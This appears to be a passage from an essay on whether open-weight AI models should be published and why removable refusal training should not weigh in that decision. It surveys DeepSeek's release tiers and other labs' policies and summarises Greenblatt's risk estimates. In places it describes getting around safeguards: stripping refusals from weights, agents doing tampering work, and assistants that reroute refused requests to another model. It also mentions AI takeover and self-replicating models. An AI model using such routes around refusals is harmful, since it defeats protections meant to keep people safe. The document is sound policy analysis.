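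AI agents that can remove refusals would change little for popular models, because people can already download copies with the refusals removed. Agents would matter more for very large models, which take expertise to run and retrain, and for less popular models whose refusals nobody has bothered to remove. They could also weaken tamper-resistant safeguards by doing the skilled work of an attack, although someone would still have to pay for the computing.

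In the earlier example of copying, the defence left each of 5,000 people with a one-in-10,000 chance of posting a stripped copy, so the chance of at least one public copy was about 39%. If agents let 50,000 people try, each with the same chance of success, the chance of a public copy rises above 99% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰).

Agents could also lower the share of users who give up after a refusal, even if nobody removes the refusal training. A company could sell an assistant that automatically sends any refused request to another model. Honest users would like this because they wouldn't have to reword a question about malware or a murder scene. But someone who wants a fake letter from the tax office would never see the refusal, so he would have no reason to reconsider. If such assistants became common, one model's refusals would deter very few of the people using them.

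Clark argues more broadly that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies can control access to powerful models, and that publishing a model like K3 undermines this assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if people accept the argument. Clark is still right that a developer gives up this control by publishing weights, and refusal training doesn't restore it.

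### Whether refusals should count in the decision to publish

Refusals can be worth training even though they should not count in the decision to publish a model. That decision should depend on how much harm people could do with the model after removing its refusals and retraining it, and on whether the benefits of publishing justify that risk. Thinking Machines decided roughly this way about Inkling.

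In the example of the stronger model, refusals prevent only 0.5% of the total harm. No estimate of catastrophic risk is accurate enough for a difference that small to affect a decision, so the benefit can be counted as zero even though it is real. Counting it would also reward developers for raising refusal rates instead of reducing what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Refusals may prevent a substantial share of everyday harms, such as abusive messages. But those harms are rarely a good reason to withhold a model that is otherwise safe to publish, since people can cause them with models already available.

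DeepSeek's December 2026 policy comes close to this approach. It assigns each model one of three tiers for each of the four kinds of risk that DeepSeek tests before a release. Separate ratings matter because a model with an average overall score could still be the most dangerous one available in biology. The table is based on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.

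| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, mitigations, a test without external guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the company's limits, and approval by the ethics committee |

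According to the Chinese news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek says that for L2 models it will prefer mitigations that still work after release. This preference should favour removing dangerous knowledge over training refusals.

But removable refusals could still influence the rating. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available mitigations make the risk acceptable. Refusal training makes a model less inclined to help with an attack, but only until someone removes the refusals. When rating a model for open release, DeepSeek should assume that the model will do anything it can.

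Outsiders may not be able to check the ratings. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. The policy's status is also unclear. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, the day after the company posted it.

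Comparing each model with those already available can also miss risk that builds up over many releases, a weakness shared by the tests from OpenAI and Thinking Machines. If ten releases in a row are each 5% more dangerous than the last, each adds little, but the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring further analysis of L2 models and a record of cumulative as well as marginal risk.

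Moonshot has a looser standard for hacking. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, ChinaTechNews reported. Taken literally, this would allow an open-weight model to equal the best closed one. DeepSeek's policy would put such a model in its strictest tier. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data for its Hy4 model to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Like Moonshot's filtering, this is an attempt to limit what a copy with its refusals removed could do. That is the right aim, even though Moonshot's results were modest.

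Developers can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of models that pose systemic risks should continuously assess and mitigate those risks. A company can do both throughout the life of a closed model. Once it has published a model's weights, it can still assess the risks, but it can't change the copies people have downloaded. Most of the mitigation for open-weight models therefore has to happen before release, and refusals are poorly suited to this because they can be removed.

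Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, weighs the harms of releasing open-weight models against the benefits. Greenblatt estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give an expected toll of 30,000 a year, so the estimate of 100,000 must depend on a larger chance or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt describes the estimate as quite uncertain.

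Despite this, Greenblatt thinks publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so publishing would offset a year's toll if it reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

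It is very hard to know whether open weights would have even that small effect. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which would probably be harmful. For reasons like these, he doesn't campaign for publication. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could withhold their most dangerous models and lose little of the research benefit.

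The mitigations Greenblatt recommends for open-weight models include filtering out virology data and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but not refusal training. Greenblatt guesses that the filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. The screening would work even against someone using a model whose refusals had been removed, as long as that person still had to buy the DNA.

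Greenblatt would probably oppose publishing models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Publishing would also look worse once models could significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. Refusals would do little to reduce the risk from faster AI research, because a model can speed up that research by helping engineers with routine requests.
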